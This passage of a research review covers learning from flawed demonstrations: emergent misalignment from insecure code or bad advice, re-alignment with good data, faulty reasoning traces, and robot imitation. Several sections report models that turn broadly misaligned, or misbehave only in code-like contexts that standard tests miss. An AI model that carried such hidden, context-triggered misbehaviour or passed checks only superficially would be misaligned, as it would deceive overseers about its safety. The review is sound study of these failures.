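Wang and colleagues then mixed good and bad answers in training sets of 6,000 examples each. With subtly wrong health advice, mild misalignment appeared once 25 per cent of the answers were bad, but with insecure code it took 75 per cent. In both fields, activation of the toxic-persona feature rose at only 5 per cent bad data, when measured misalignment was still zero.

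Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also fine-tuned GPT-4o, but measured skill as well as harmfulness. Each training set had 6,000 examples from one of four fields, and between 10 and 90 per cent of them were wrong. A model graded the answers to questions from that field, and separately judged answers to questions outside it. The table shows the percentage of poor or dangerous answers in the field and of harmful answers outside it, by the share of bad training data.

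| Field and type of error | In field, 10% bad | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | Outside, 75% bad | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, obvious | 3 | 5 | 10 | 29 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Finance, obvious | 0 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 85 | 9.5 | 22.5 |
| Finance, subtle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 67 | 5.0 | 38.9 |
| Health, obvious | 0 | 0 | 9 | 56 | 77 | – | – |
| Health, subtle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 84 | – | – |
| Law, obvious | 0 | 1 | 8 | 41 | 90 | 2.3 | 29.7 |
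| Law, subtle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 85 | 0 | 46.5 |

(The in-field figures follow from the paper's counts, because its own percentage column shows 0 wherever no answer was bad. Where the outside figures for health should be, the paper prints the finance results a second time.)

The fine-tuned models remained largely competent when bad answers made up a minority of the training data. When a quarter of the data was wrong, at most 5 per cent of their answers were poor or dangerous, compared with 4 per cent on code for GPT-4o without fine-tuning. Harmful answers outside the field they were trained on appeared only when 75 per cent of the data was bad, and never when that field was code.

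The paper gives three incompatible accounts of these results. Bad data making up 10 to 25 per cent of the training set dramatically degrades skill but not moral alignment according to the abstract, has insignificant effects on both according to the results section, and causes a dramatic drop in both even at 10 per cent according to the conclusion. The counts support the results section. Two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, a company that supplies training data, and the conclusion's warning about data quality suits its business.

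One measure does fall sharply with 10 per cent bad data, but the errors probably did not cause the fall. Before fine-tuning, 89 of GPT-4o's 100 finance answers got the top grade. Afterwards only 16 did, but the number was similar with 25 per cent bad data (14) and 50 per cent (17). The study has no model fine-tuned only on correct answers (the point labelled 100 per cent correct is GPT-4o without fine-tuning), so it can't separate the effect of bad answers from the effect of fine-tuning on this style of answer.

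The sharp change somewhere past 50 per cent bad data may be largely due to the sampling temperature, which Ouyang and colleagues set to zero. At temperature zero, bad answers almost disappear as long as good ones are more likely. Studies of emergent misalignment usually sample at temperature one, where less likely answers still appear. A score of zero at 50 per cent bad data is therefore compatible with the mild misalignment OpenAI found at 25 per cent.

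When 75 per cent of the data was bad, subtle errors did less damage than obvious ones, both in the field and outside it. At 90 per cent, subtle errors did more damage outside the field. Wang and colleagues likewise found slightly more misalignment from subtle errors when all the data was bad. Part of that difference may come from the measurement, because their grader set absurd answers aside as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of them.

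### Which fields and which models

Training on insecure code has a comparatively mild effect. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, from 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, Qwen3-235B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1, became misaligned in both training runs. An earlier test by Dickson on nine open models, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises, found that 0.68 per cent of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, against 0.07 per cent before.

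All 12 of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned after training on reckless medical advice. Bad advice in other fields can also misalign small models. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that more than 95 per cent of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3's answers were aligned before it was trained on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Afterwards, more than 40 per cent were misaligned.

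Some of this gap between code and advice may come from the tasks used in the tests. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained each model on harmful answers from one of 12 combinations of topic (medicine, finance or sport) and task (giving advice, tutoring, critique or summarising), then tested it on all 12. Harmful behaviour spread readily between topics but less readily between tasks, except between giving advice and tutoring, both of which can involve telling people what to do.

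More than half of the 44 questions that Wang and colleagues used concern health, dangerous activities or unethical schemes, and many ask for advice. A model that has learned to give bad advice will do badly on those even if its character hasn't changed more broadly. For instance, one of Ouyang and colleagues' finance models told a user to pour water on burning oil. A model that had only learned to answer practical questions wrongly would also give this dangerous answer, but that explanation is less convincing when a model proposes a bank robbery.

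Researchers have started to measure these outcomes separately. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) use 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery, discrimination and made-up facts. They leave out items on the same subject as the training data and also measure general ability. Across eight open models and 13 harmful datasets, models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had become worse. Because they exclude items by subject, however, a general habit of giving bad advice could still raise the scores.

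Misalignment can spread even when the training data contains no bad answers. Askin and colleagues made a teacher misaligned, then used it to train a student on harmless prompts. Both had started from the same original model. The student became misaligned even under on-policy distillation, and more strongly than under SFT on the teacher's answers. A misaligned teacher's errors are all biased in the same direction, unlike a noisy expert's random mistakes.

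### Shorter and gentler training

The effect of bad data depends on the number and size of the training steps as well as on the share of bad data in the training set. A model that takes more or larger steps on the same data moves further towards imitating it.

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model throughout its training on insecure code, which took about 40 steps of 128 examples each. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the last copy without statistically significant misalignment had learned, on average, 93 per cent of the coding task. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that point by step 8, after about 1,000 examples. OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not give developers such copies of GPT-4o, so for that model the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, to 3 per cent of the default. The model kept 97.7 per cent of its performance on the task, and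 its misalignment fell by 76.5 per cent.

However, the "task" here is writing insecure code. Gentler training prevented the more alarming failure, the error spreading beyond its field, but did nothing to stop the model from learning the error. If a developer's training set contains unnoticed mistakes, the model would still learn them. Finding the safe copy also requires a second model trained on correct answers for comparison, so the developer has to know already which answers are wrong.

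This separation was not possible with medical advice. On average, misalignment set in when the models had learned 38.6 per cent of the task, and no model could learn 90 per cent of it without becoming misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the similarity between reckless advice to patients and what their questions about harm and safety measure. A broader loss of truthfulness affected seven of the 12 models, but it came later in training. Stopping early avoided it in four of the six cases they analysed, without giving up more than a tenth of the task.

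### Re-alignment with good examples

A small amount of good data might reverse the misalignment caused by bad data. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it further on secure ones. After 35 steps of four examples each (140 in total, though the paper says 120), 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well, with 0.5 per cent of answers still misaligned.

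On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had still not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice was also more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Good examples unrelated to coding seem to suppress the wider bad behaviour more than the insecure coding that led to it.

Askin and colleagues agree that the good examples don't have to match the bad ones. In their experiments, aligned data from almost any of the 12 combinations of topic and job brought misalignment close to zero.

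It is less certain how few safe examples are enough to realign a model. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice no longer affected it. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the risky advice could misalign the model again. Answer length is the sort of surface feature that a few dozen demonstrations can change, as the studies of ChatGPT imitation and LIMA found. A model may therefore pass an alignment test only because it has learned to write long, careful-looking answers.

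This evidence comes from one model and mainly one dataset, and it doesn't show that OpenAI's result has the same cause. But it does mean that the claim that 120 examples are enough needs testing with good and bad answers of equal length before anyone relies on it.

### Good examples that hide the problem

Most examples in a real training set are good, and the bad ones usually differ from the rest in more than quality. They may come from one supplier or deal with one subject. The model can then learn to behave well in general but badly in situations that resemble the bad examples.

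In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat. On the standard questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when 90 per cent of the training data was insecure code. When the same questions came in a format resembling a programming task, the rate was 22.3 per cent with 20 per cent insecure code and 25.0 per cent with 90 per cent. Some misalignment remained when insecure code made up 5 per cent of the data, the same share at which Wang and colleagues saw the toxic-persona feature rise. At that level, the standard questions probably fail to detect a change that has already happened.

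OpenAI found misalignment on ordinary questions when 75 per cent of the training data was insecure code, while Dubiński and colleagues found almost none at 90 per cent. The difference probably comes from the good data they mixed in. OpenAI used secure answers to the same kind of programming request, so the request did not indicate whether the answer would be secure. Dubiński and colleagues used chat, which is easy to distinguish from code, so a model can fit both by learning a separate behaviour for each.

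Training on good examples afterwards can also leave some misalignment behind. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. It looked aligned on the standard questions but still gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time in the code-like format, compared with zero for the original model. Including a harmless reason in the training data, which had prevented misalignment in the first experiments, also proved less protective than it had seemed. GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the questions mentioned a similar purpose, though GPT-4o did so only 0.3 per cent of the time.

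Ordinary tests of skill or honesty would not have revealed such a model. In a related experiment, GPT-4o trained on harmful recipes did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

### Good examples that strengthen the problem

Clean data did not make matters worse in any of these experiments, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues reported cases where it did in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026). They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on answers that satisfied a grading rule while missing the point of the task. Training on this data alone raised the share of misaligned answers only from 4.3 to 6.7 per cent in the context that came with the bad examples. When 20 per cent of the examples were bad and the rest were clean answers to similar tasks, the share in that context was 15.7 per cent, while in an ordinary context it stayed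 near the original level.

Their explanation is a small regression model. Every bad example has two properties. It belongs to a certain kind of task, and it has some distinguishing feature, such as a layout that only one source uses. With bad examples alone, nothing shows which property goes with the bad behaviour. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, then attributes the behaviour to the task, because the task is the more prominent property. The behaviour stays out of ordinary conversation, which involves a different task. Clean examples of the same task rule that explanation out and leave the distinguishing feature as the only candidate. The behaviour can now appear wherever the feature does. The model gives the share of the behaviour that carries over to such conversations as

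$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of bad and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for clean examples that are unrelated to the bad ones to 1 for the same kind of task. The constants a and c describe how strongly the penalty resists blaming the task and the feature, and a is much smaller than c. With the constants the paper uses for illustration (a = 50 and c = 1,500) and 5,000 bad examples, L is 0.03 without clean data. It rises to 0.74 with 25,000 clean examples of the same kind, and stays at 0.03 if the clean examples are unrelated.

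In the experiments, too, the increase in misalignment was largest when the clean data closely resembled the bad data. When the clean data were school mathematics problems, misalignment was no higher than with the bad examples alone. In a related experiment, the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the distinguishing feature.

The experiments used small models and specially constructed datasets, and the misalignment figures come from the worst point in each training run. The regression leaves out the training algorithm, and it cannot explain why a large enough number of bad examples sometimes has an effect without any clean data. So the result is no reason to think that adding good demonstrations usually backfires. But it does undermine the natural safety check of training a model on a suspect batch alone and approving the batch if the model shows no misalignment. Clarke and colleagues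 suggest removing features that identify a source before mixing data from several sources, but they have not tested this.

### Forecasting failures from the data

The share of bad data doesn't determine the outcome, which makes failures harder to predict. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict them before training. They fine-tuned 17 models on various combinations of 32 datasets and checked for 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception. They counted a failure if it became significantly more common and the increase exceeded the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model.

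Sixteen of the datasets were real post-training collections with 0, 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the examples replaced by flawed ones. The flaws were flattery, hidden uncertainty and invented facts, all of which human writers might well supply. In the collection with added flattery, failures became only slightly more common as the share of flattering examples rose from 0 to 50 per cent.

Whether a failure appeared depended more on the dataset than on the model or the type of failure. In the forecaster's training data, the dataset accounted for 33 per cent of the variation, the model for 19 per cent and the type of failure for 8 per cent. The remaining 40 per cent came from the interaction between model and dataset, together with measurement noise. A dataset that harms one model may therefore leave another unaffected.

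Leading models predicted failures poorly when asked directly, scoring between 0.48 and 0.65 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The score is how often a forecast gives a higher probability to a case in which the failure appeared than to one in which it did not. Another system scored 0.80 on models and datasets it had not seen before. It had a model rate how coherently and broadly each dataset encouraged misbehaviour, then combined the ratings with past failure rates. The most useful rating was how strongly the data pushed towards any kind of misbehaviour, which fits the idea that models pick up a general character from bad examples. The outcomes all came from multiple-choice questions, so the forecasts may not carry over to open conversation.

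Any safe percentage of bad data therefore applies only to a particular case. With the same model and 6,000 examples, it was three times as high for insecure code as for bad health advice. It also depends on how subtle the errors are, how long training lasts, whether the good examples resemble the bad ones, and whether the model is tested in a context like the one the bad examples came from. A developer who needs a number has to measure it with the intended model, data and training settings, using both ordinary test questions and ones that resemble the suspect examples.

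## Experiments with faulty reasoning steps

A model trained on wrong advice learns to give wrong advice. Demonstrations of reasoning are less simple because the expert writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before giving an answer. The model copies both, but researchers usually grade only its answers to new problems. A model can therefore copy traces full of mistakes and still get better at answering, as happened in several experiments.

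### Wrong numbers and scrambled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the solutions as long reasoning traces, in which it checks its work and abandons approaches that fail. Qwen's average score on four benchmarks rose from 54.2 to 66.3 per cent. (The paper's table gives the starting average as 56.7, but the four scores beside it average 54.2.) Another copy of Qwen, trained on the same number of traces that all ended in a wrong answer, still reached 63.1 per cent.

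The researchers also damaged the correct traces in five ways and trained a new copy of the model on each version. The table gives the average score by how much of the material they changed.

| Damage to the correct traces | 20–33% changed | 50–70% changed | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits replaced at random | 64.5 | 62.0 | 2.7 |
| Sentences with words like "wait" removed | 62.3 | 65.9 | 63.0 |
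| Steps shuffled | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Steps deleted | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Steps replaced with ones from other solutions | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

Wrong final answers in the traces lowered the student's score by 3.2 points, roughly a quarter of the about 12 points that correct traces had added. The 3.2-point figure is imprecise because most of it comes from the AIME 2024 competition, where the student solved 9 of 30 problems instead of 12.

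Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its steps hardly does. Their results with heavier damage support this, since shuffling two thirds of the steps lowered the score by 9.1 points, while randomising 70 per cent of the digits lowered it by 4.3. In the first column of the table, however, damage to structure lowered scores about as much as damage to content, and the worst result in the whole table came from changing content alone.

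The theory of noisy experts helps explain why replacing 70 per cent of the digits was tolerable and replacing all of them was not. A random replacement is sometimes the original digit, so with 70 per cent replaced, the right digit still appears 37 per cent of the time and each wrong one 7 per cent. With every digit replaced, all ten are equally likely.

This student coped with far more noise than the 20 per cent that had kept a model from learning addition through SFT. In that earlier experiment, each wrong sum fed into every later one. Here the researchers changed the digits after the teacher had finished, so later steps still followed from the right numbers. This student also knew how to add before training began.

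Models trained on scrambled reasoning learn that one step need not follow from the last. After training on fully shuffled traces, a model began over 92 per cent of its responses with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Models trained on traces with steps borrowed from other solutions referred to a "Case 2" without a "Case 1", even though each borrowed step was coherent and came from a correct solution.

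Training on short worked solutions gave worse results than training on long, wrong ones. The short solutions in the public dataset NuminaMath lowered the same model's average to 43.8 per cent, well below its average before training.

### Teachers weaker than their students

The teacher in those experiments was a strong model. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) instead used teachers smaller than their students. Each teacher had learned to reason through reinforcement learning and wrote one solution per training problem. The researchers then trained students on all the solutions, only the correct ones, or only the incorrect ones. The students' scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

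| Student | Teacher | Before | Wrong answers only | All traces | Right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5B | 30.7 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 50.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14B | 38.9 | 55.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 |

Training on wrong traces alone gave these students between 65 and 83 per cent of the improvement that training on right ones did. Every student still did best on right traces alone, so discarding the wrong ones helped even though it shrank the dataset. (According to the paper's text, the smallest student did better on wrong traces than on all of them, but the paper's table shows the reverse.) The comparison isn't quite clean, because a teacher fails more often on hard problems, so the two sets differ in difficulty and probably in size.

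Wrong traces from a model can also be better than correct ones from people. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, had Gemma-2-27B-IT solve each problem 64 times and kept one solution with a right answer and one with a wrong answer where they could. They trained smaller models on each set, and on the human-written solutions that come with the benchmarks. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B, in per cent:

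| Benchmark | Human-written | Human-written, paraphrased by the larger model | Model-written, wrong answers | Model-written, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 17 | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| GSM8K (school problems) | 29 | – | 40 | 38 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 22 | 28 | 26 | 29 |
| Countdown (reach a target number) | – | – | 16 | 36 |

The human-written solutions are a weak baseline on MATH. Before any fine-tuning, the model scored 17 per cent when its prompt included four worked examples, so training on wrong traces added two points, or ten problems out of 500. The scores are also the highest each model reached on the test problems during training, which inflates all of them. The GSM8K result is more impressive, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern there, with 39 per cent for human solutions, 59 for wrong traces and 58 for right ones.

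Countdown showed the opposite result. Its solutions are short chains of arithmetic that must reach an exact number, and training on right answers helped more than twice as much as training on wrong ones.

### Filtering by the final answer

Developers commonly discard any reasoning trace that ends in a wrong answer. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) report that this made their model worse. They wanted Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, to produce shorter traces, so they trained it on 1,000 of its own, shortening those for easy problems. Only 421 of the traces had correct answers. The model scored 50.0 per cent on the AIME 2025 competition and 53.3 per cent on the HMMT 2025 competition when trained on all the traces, but 43.3 and 33.3 per cent when trained only on those with correct answers.

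This is weak evidence against filtering, because the unfiltered set was more than twice as large and contained harder problems. The filter mainly removed long traces on problems that were difficult for the model. A fairer test would compare the 421 correct traces with 421 unfiltered ones of similar difficulty.

The benchmarks are also small, with 30 problems each, so the gaps amount to two problems on one and six on the other. The standard error of such a difference is about 13 percentage points. In the paper's main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, the model trained on the unfiltered set scores only 32.7 per cent on HMMT 2025, slightly less than the 33.3 reported for the filtered set. In the same comparison, the model scored 73.3 per cent on AIME 2025 before this training, so training on either dataset lowered its score on that benchmark.

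The case for keeping wrong traces is stronger when the model will face tasks outside its training field. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that adding wrong traces to correct ones improved results on such tasks. They attribute the improvement to valid intermediate steps in the wrong traces and to a slower fall in the training loss, which leaves the model less closely fitted to its examples. The weak-teacher study offers slight support for this. On GPQA, its only benchmark outside mathematics, two of the three students did better with wrong traces than with right ones, though by only five questions out of 198.

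The benefit may come from having more varied traces rather than from the wrong ones themselves. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) compared a training set that included wrong traces with one of equal size that had additional distinct correct traces instead. Average scores on general reasoning were nearly identical, at 43.7 and 43.4. If variety explains the benefit, a developer who can easily get more correct solutions would lose little by filtering out wrong ones. But for problems the teacher rarely solves, there may be no correct solutions to add.

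### Why a wrong trace can teach

The simplest explanation is that most steps in a wrong trace are correct. A 40-step solution that first goes wrong at step 35 still has 34 sound steps to copy. Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong-answer traces from each of two models and judged that six from one and seven from the other had only minor problems. They then prompted the larger Gemma model to write traces that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with correct ones. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MATH fell as the share of flawed traces rose, from 23 per cent with none to 18 per cent with a quarter, 14 per cent with half and 8 per cent when all were flawed.

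A second possibility is that the traces bring out a skill the student already has, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict. If so, a wrong trace can still lead the student to work at length and check its work, while the arithmetic comes from pretraining. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on correct traces raised accuracy about as much as giving the original model 2 to 16 attempts per problem and counting the best. Llama 3.1 8B, which solved under 10 per cent of one benchmark even with eight attempts, gained only marginally from correct traces. Students with little existing skill might therefore gain even less from wrong traces.

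Wrong traces from a model may also suit the learner better because their wording is closer to the learner's own. The paraphrasing test supports this. The larger Gemma model reworded the human solutions, with instructions to keep them correct and add no details. The reworded solutions were slightly more predictable to the student, and it learned more from them. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, they were the best training data, leading to a score of 37 per cent on MATH, against 34 per cent with the larger model's own correct traces.

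The thoroughly flawed traces produced the worst student, even though they were about as predictable to Gemma-2-2B as the good ones, with starting losses of 0.59 and 0.57 against 0.86 for human solutions. Style seems to affect how easily a student learns from a trace, but the correctness of the steps still determines whether what it learns is useful.

### Traces from a different problem

A more radical explanation is that the meaning of a trace hardly matters. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes. Each trace listed the squares that A\*, a standard search algorithm, had examined. The researchers then gave every maze the trace from a different maze but kept the correct path as the answer. The models started from random parameters, so the traces could not have brought out a skill learned in pretraining.

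The mismatched traces worked slightly better than the correct ones on the type of maze used in training. When models trained on cave-like layouts were tested on another type of maze, the mismatched traces worked far better, at 95.4 per cent against 62.1. Consistency seemed to be what mattered. When the researchers mismatched only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the proportion grew. A real dataset with a minority of irrelevant traces would be in the part of that range where accuracy was lower.

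A later study involving two of the same researchers limits this conclusion. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model on artificial school mathematics problems in which a program can check every step. The training problems needed up to 15 operations, and some test problems needed more. The table compares the percentage of problems solved in the two studies.

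| Training traces | Mazes of the training type | Arithmetic, up to 15 operations | Arithmetic, 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trace, answer only | 10.0 | 87.6 | 18.0 |
| Correct | 79.9 | 100.0 | 83.3 |
| From another problem | 83.3 | 81.7 | 16.5 |

In arithmetic, an irrelevant trace was worse than none. The 81.7 per cent comes mostly from short problems, and accuracy drops to 19.9 per cent on problems with exactly 15 operations. Always answering zero would score about 15 per cent. Arithmetic may differ from mazes because each operation uses the previous result, so the model benefits from having that result in its text. In a maze, the extra words may help just by giving the model more computation before it answers.

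Partly unreadable traces did much less damage. When the researchers scrambled the words in the first 10 per cent of each trace's sentences, the model solved 83.9 per cent of the 20-operation problems, as many as with clean traces. When they scrambled the first 30 per cent, it solved 43.5 per cent. So a trace can be useful without being a valid argument, but in this task the later steps had to belong to the problem.

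### Right answers with invalid steps

The arithmetic study also shows that filtering by final answer misses some faulty reasoning. Even after training only on valid traces, the model used invalid reasoning in 0.5 per cent of its correct answers at 15 operations and 31.6 per cent at 23. Over half of these invalid traces at 23 operations had no errors in form or arithmetic. Nearly all of those used the wrong quantity somewhere, which a reader would notice only by comparing the trace with the problem.

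Larger models also reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. In one of Chandra and colleagues' examples, a student must choose four courses, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. Gemma's solution counts some combinations twice and omits others, but still arrives at the correct total of nine. The researchers read ten of Gemma's traces that had correct answers and found that four were fundamentally flawed.

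The final answer is therefore a poor label for the quality of the reasoning. Filtering by final answer discards many traces that are mostly sound and keeps some that are not. The poor label also makes the experiments harder to interpret, because when wrong-answer traces work almost as well as demonstrations as right-answer ones do, the two sets may differ less in their reasoning than their labels suggest.

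### What reinforcement learning repairs

Many reasoning models go through reinforcement learning after SFT, with a reward for correct final answers. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested whether this second stage undoes faults from the first. They introduced six kinds of realistic error into GSM8K solutions, such as dividing instead of multiplying, and usually carried each error through to the end. They varied the type, position and proportion of errors to produce 361 versions of the training set for OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model.

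After SFT alone, average accuracy fell steadily from 43.6 per cent with clean data to 13.8 per cent when every example was corrupt. A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. The drop was much larger than the one wrong answers caused in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. The smaller model was less capable to begin with, and every corrupted example contained a deliberate error. The worst combination was a correct trace followed by a wrong answer, which trains the model to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning.

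Reinforcement learning brought accuracy back to about 60 per cent whatever the proportion of corrupt examples. Across the versions, accuracy before this stage barely correlated with accuracy after it. When SFT used only eight examples, each with one line of wrong arithmetic, the model reached 69.3 per cent after reinforcement learning. These examples were enough to show it the layout of a solution. It reached 60.7 per cent when SFT used clean GSM8K solutions and 35.0 per cent without SFT. Misra and colleagues infer that SFT supplies the form of an answer and reinforcement learning supplies the skill. They note that they tested only one small model and one dataset.

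An earlier experiment on Countdown supports these findings. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Llama did equally well after reinforcement learning whether its first demonstrations had right or wrong solutions, provided that they showed habits such as checking results and backtracking.

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers without making its reasoning valid. In the maze study, it raised one model's accuracy from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, while the share of correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. Models trained on mismatched traces also improved, but never produced a valid trace. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that training on a few dozen expert traces before reinforcement learning made the later reasoning easier to verify and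 increased its effect on the answer. The quality of demonstrations can therefore matter to a developer who wants to read a model's reasoning, even if it does not affect the final score.

### Advice and values

These results all come from tasks whose answers a program can check, and there is reason to doubt that they carry over to advice or moral judgement. In mathematics, a student model can learn from a faulty trace and still solve a new problem correctly, but with advice it will usually repeat the content of the demonstrations. A model trained on well-organised arguments for the mistaken advice to tilt the head back during a nosebleed may just argue for it more convincingly.

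Random digits favour no particular wrong answer, and pretraining includes a great deal of correct arithmetic that can counteract them. A developer can't rely on either protection when the error is systematic, such as a common misconception or a habit of flattery. Reinforcement learning could correct the arithmetic errors because GSM8K has an answer key. For a question about whether to report a friend's misconduct, the reward would have to come from people or from a model of their judgements, and either may share the demonstrators' mistakes.

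These experiments also measured accuracy, which would not reveal a change in a model's character. OpenAI's researchers found that training models on deliberately wrong answers, including answers in mathematics, made them broadly misaligned. Training on honest but failed attempts may not have this effect, because they read like the work of someone trying to get the answer right. Researchers could test this by asking the student models from these experiments the same questions about harm and honesty that were put to models trained on bad advice.

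## Experiments with people demonstrating tasks to robots

In most of the experiments so far, the expert was a model or a program, because researchers can control how often those make mistakes. Human experts are harder to study. Two people writing answers for a language model rarely get the same prompts, and whoever grades the answers may share their misconceptions. Robotics experiments largely avoid both problems. Several people can steer the same robot arm through the same task, and researchers can record each person's experience and count how often the trained robot succeeds. The learners in the older robotics studies were also small networks trained only on the demonstrations, so they had little other knowledge to make up for a poor expert.

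### Six operators and the same tasks

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues had six people remotely control simulated robot arms. Two operators were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each gave 50 demonstrations per task. One experienced operator also gave 200 per task. The dataset, robomimic, is still in use, for example in *RoMAN-Flow* (2026).

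The researchers compared plain behaviour cloning, which chooses each action from the current situation alone, with a version that has a memory of earlier steps. The table gives success rates in per cent for putting a can in a bin and fitting a square nut onto a rod.

| Operators | Demonstrations | Can, plain | Can, memory | Nut, plain | Nut, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One experienced | 200 | 95 | 100 | 79 | 84 |
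| All six | 300 | 86 | 100 | 53 | 78 |
| Two experienced | 100 | 83 | 99 | 59 | 66 |
| Two adequate | 100 | 72 | 95 | 27 | 45 |
| Two inexperienced | 100 | 57 | 92 | 22 | 39 |
| Experienced and adequate pairs | 200 | 91 | 100 | 57 | 74 |
| Experienced and inexperienced pairs | 200 | 76 | 100 | 47 | 73 |

With equal numbers of demonstrations, robots trained on less skilled operators' demonstrations succeeded less often in every comparison. The effect of adding poor demonstrations to good ones depended on the learner. On the nut task, adding the inexperienced pair's demonstrations to the experienced pair's lowered the success rate of plain cloning from 59 to 47 per cent, but raised that of the version with memory from 66 to 73 per cent. For the version with memory, the adequate pair's demonstrations were hardly more useful than the inexperienced pair's.

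Mandlekar and colleagues point out that people act on more than what is in front of them, including what they have just done. One operator may grasp the nut by its handle and another by its side. A learner without memory can switch between the two plans partway through. Memory probably lets a learner tell which plan it has begun.

These results don't show that poor demonstrations are as good as additional expert ones, because there was no set of 200 demonstrations from the experienced pair for comparison. The success rates are also optimistic because they come from the best point in each training run. Choosing a point without testing the robot lowered them by 10 to 100 per cent of their value. The weaker operators' demonstrations were worse mainly because they took longer, so they were closer to doing the task clumsily than to showing the robot the wrong thing to do.

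One test did include failed demonstrations. From each of 100 starting positions, an operator once put the can in the bin and once threw it outside. A robot that copied these demonstrations perfectly would succeed half the time. Plain cloning succeeded 64 per cent of the time and the version with memory 70 per cent. Both learned more of the successful behaviour than a perfect copy would, but neither reliably avoided the failures.

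### When a wider range of situations helps

Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, tried to define what makes one set of demonstrations better than another. By their definition, demonstrations are high quality when the learner trained on them ends up in much the same situations as the expert. Two properties affect this.

Action divergence is the distance between the learner's actions and the expert's in the same situation. Write ρ_θ and ρ_E for the distributions of situations that learner and expert visit over T steps, and ρ_θ^t for the learner's at step t. Then

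$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_\theta\,\|\,\rho_E)\;\le\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(T-t)\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\theta^t}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^E(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

In a 100-step task, a mismatch at the start counts ten times as much as one with ten steps left, because it has longer to compound. The expert also affects action divergence, because someone who reacts differently each time in the same situation is hard to copy from a few examples.

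Transition diversity is how much the next situation varies after the same action in the same situation. Pushing a cup across a slippery table has high transition diversity because the same push sends the cup to a different place each time. This variation widens the range of situations the demonstrations cover without making the expert less consistent.

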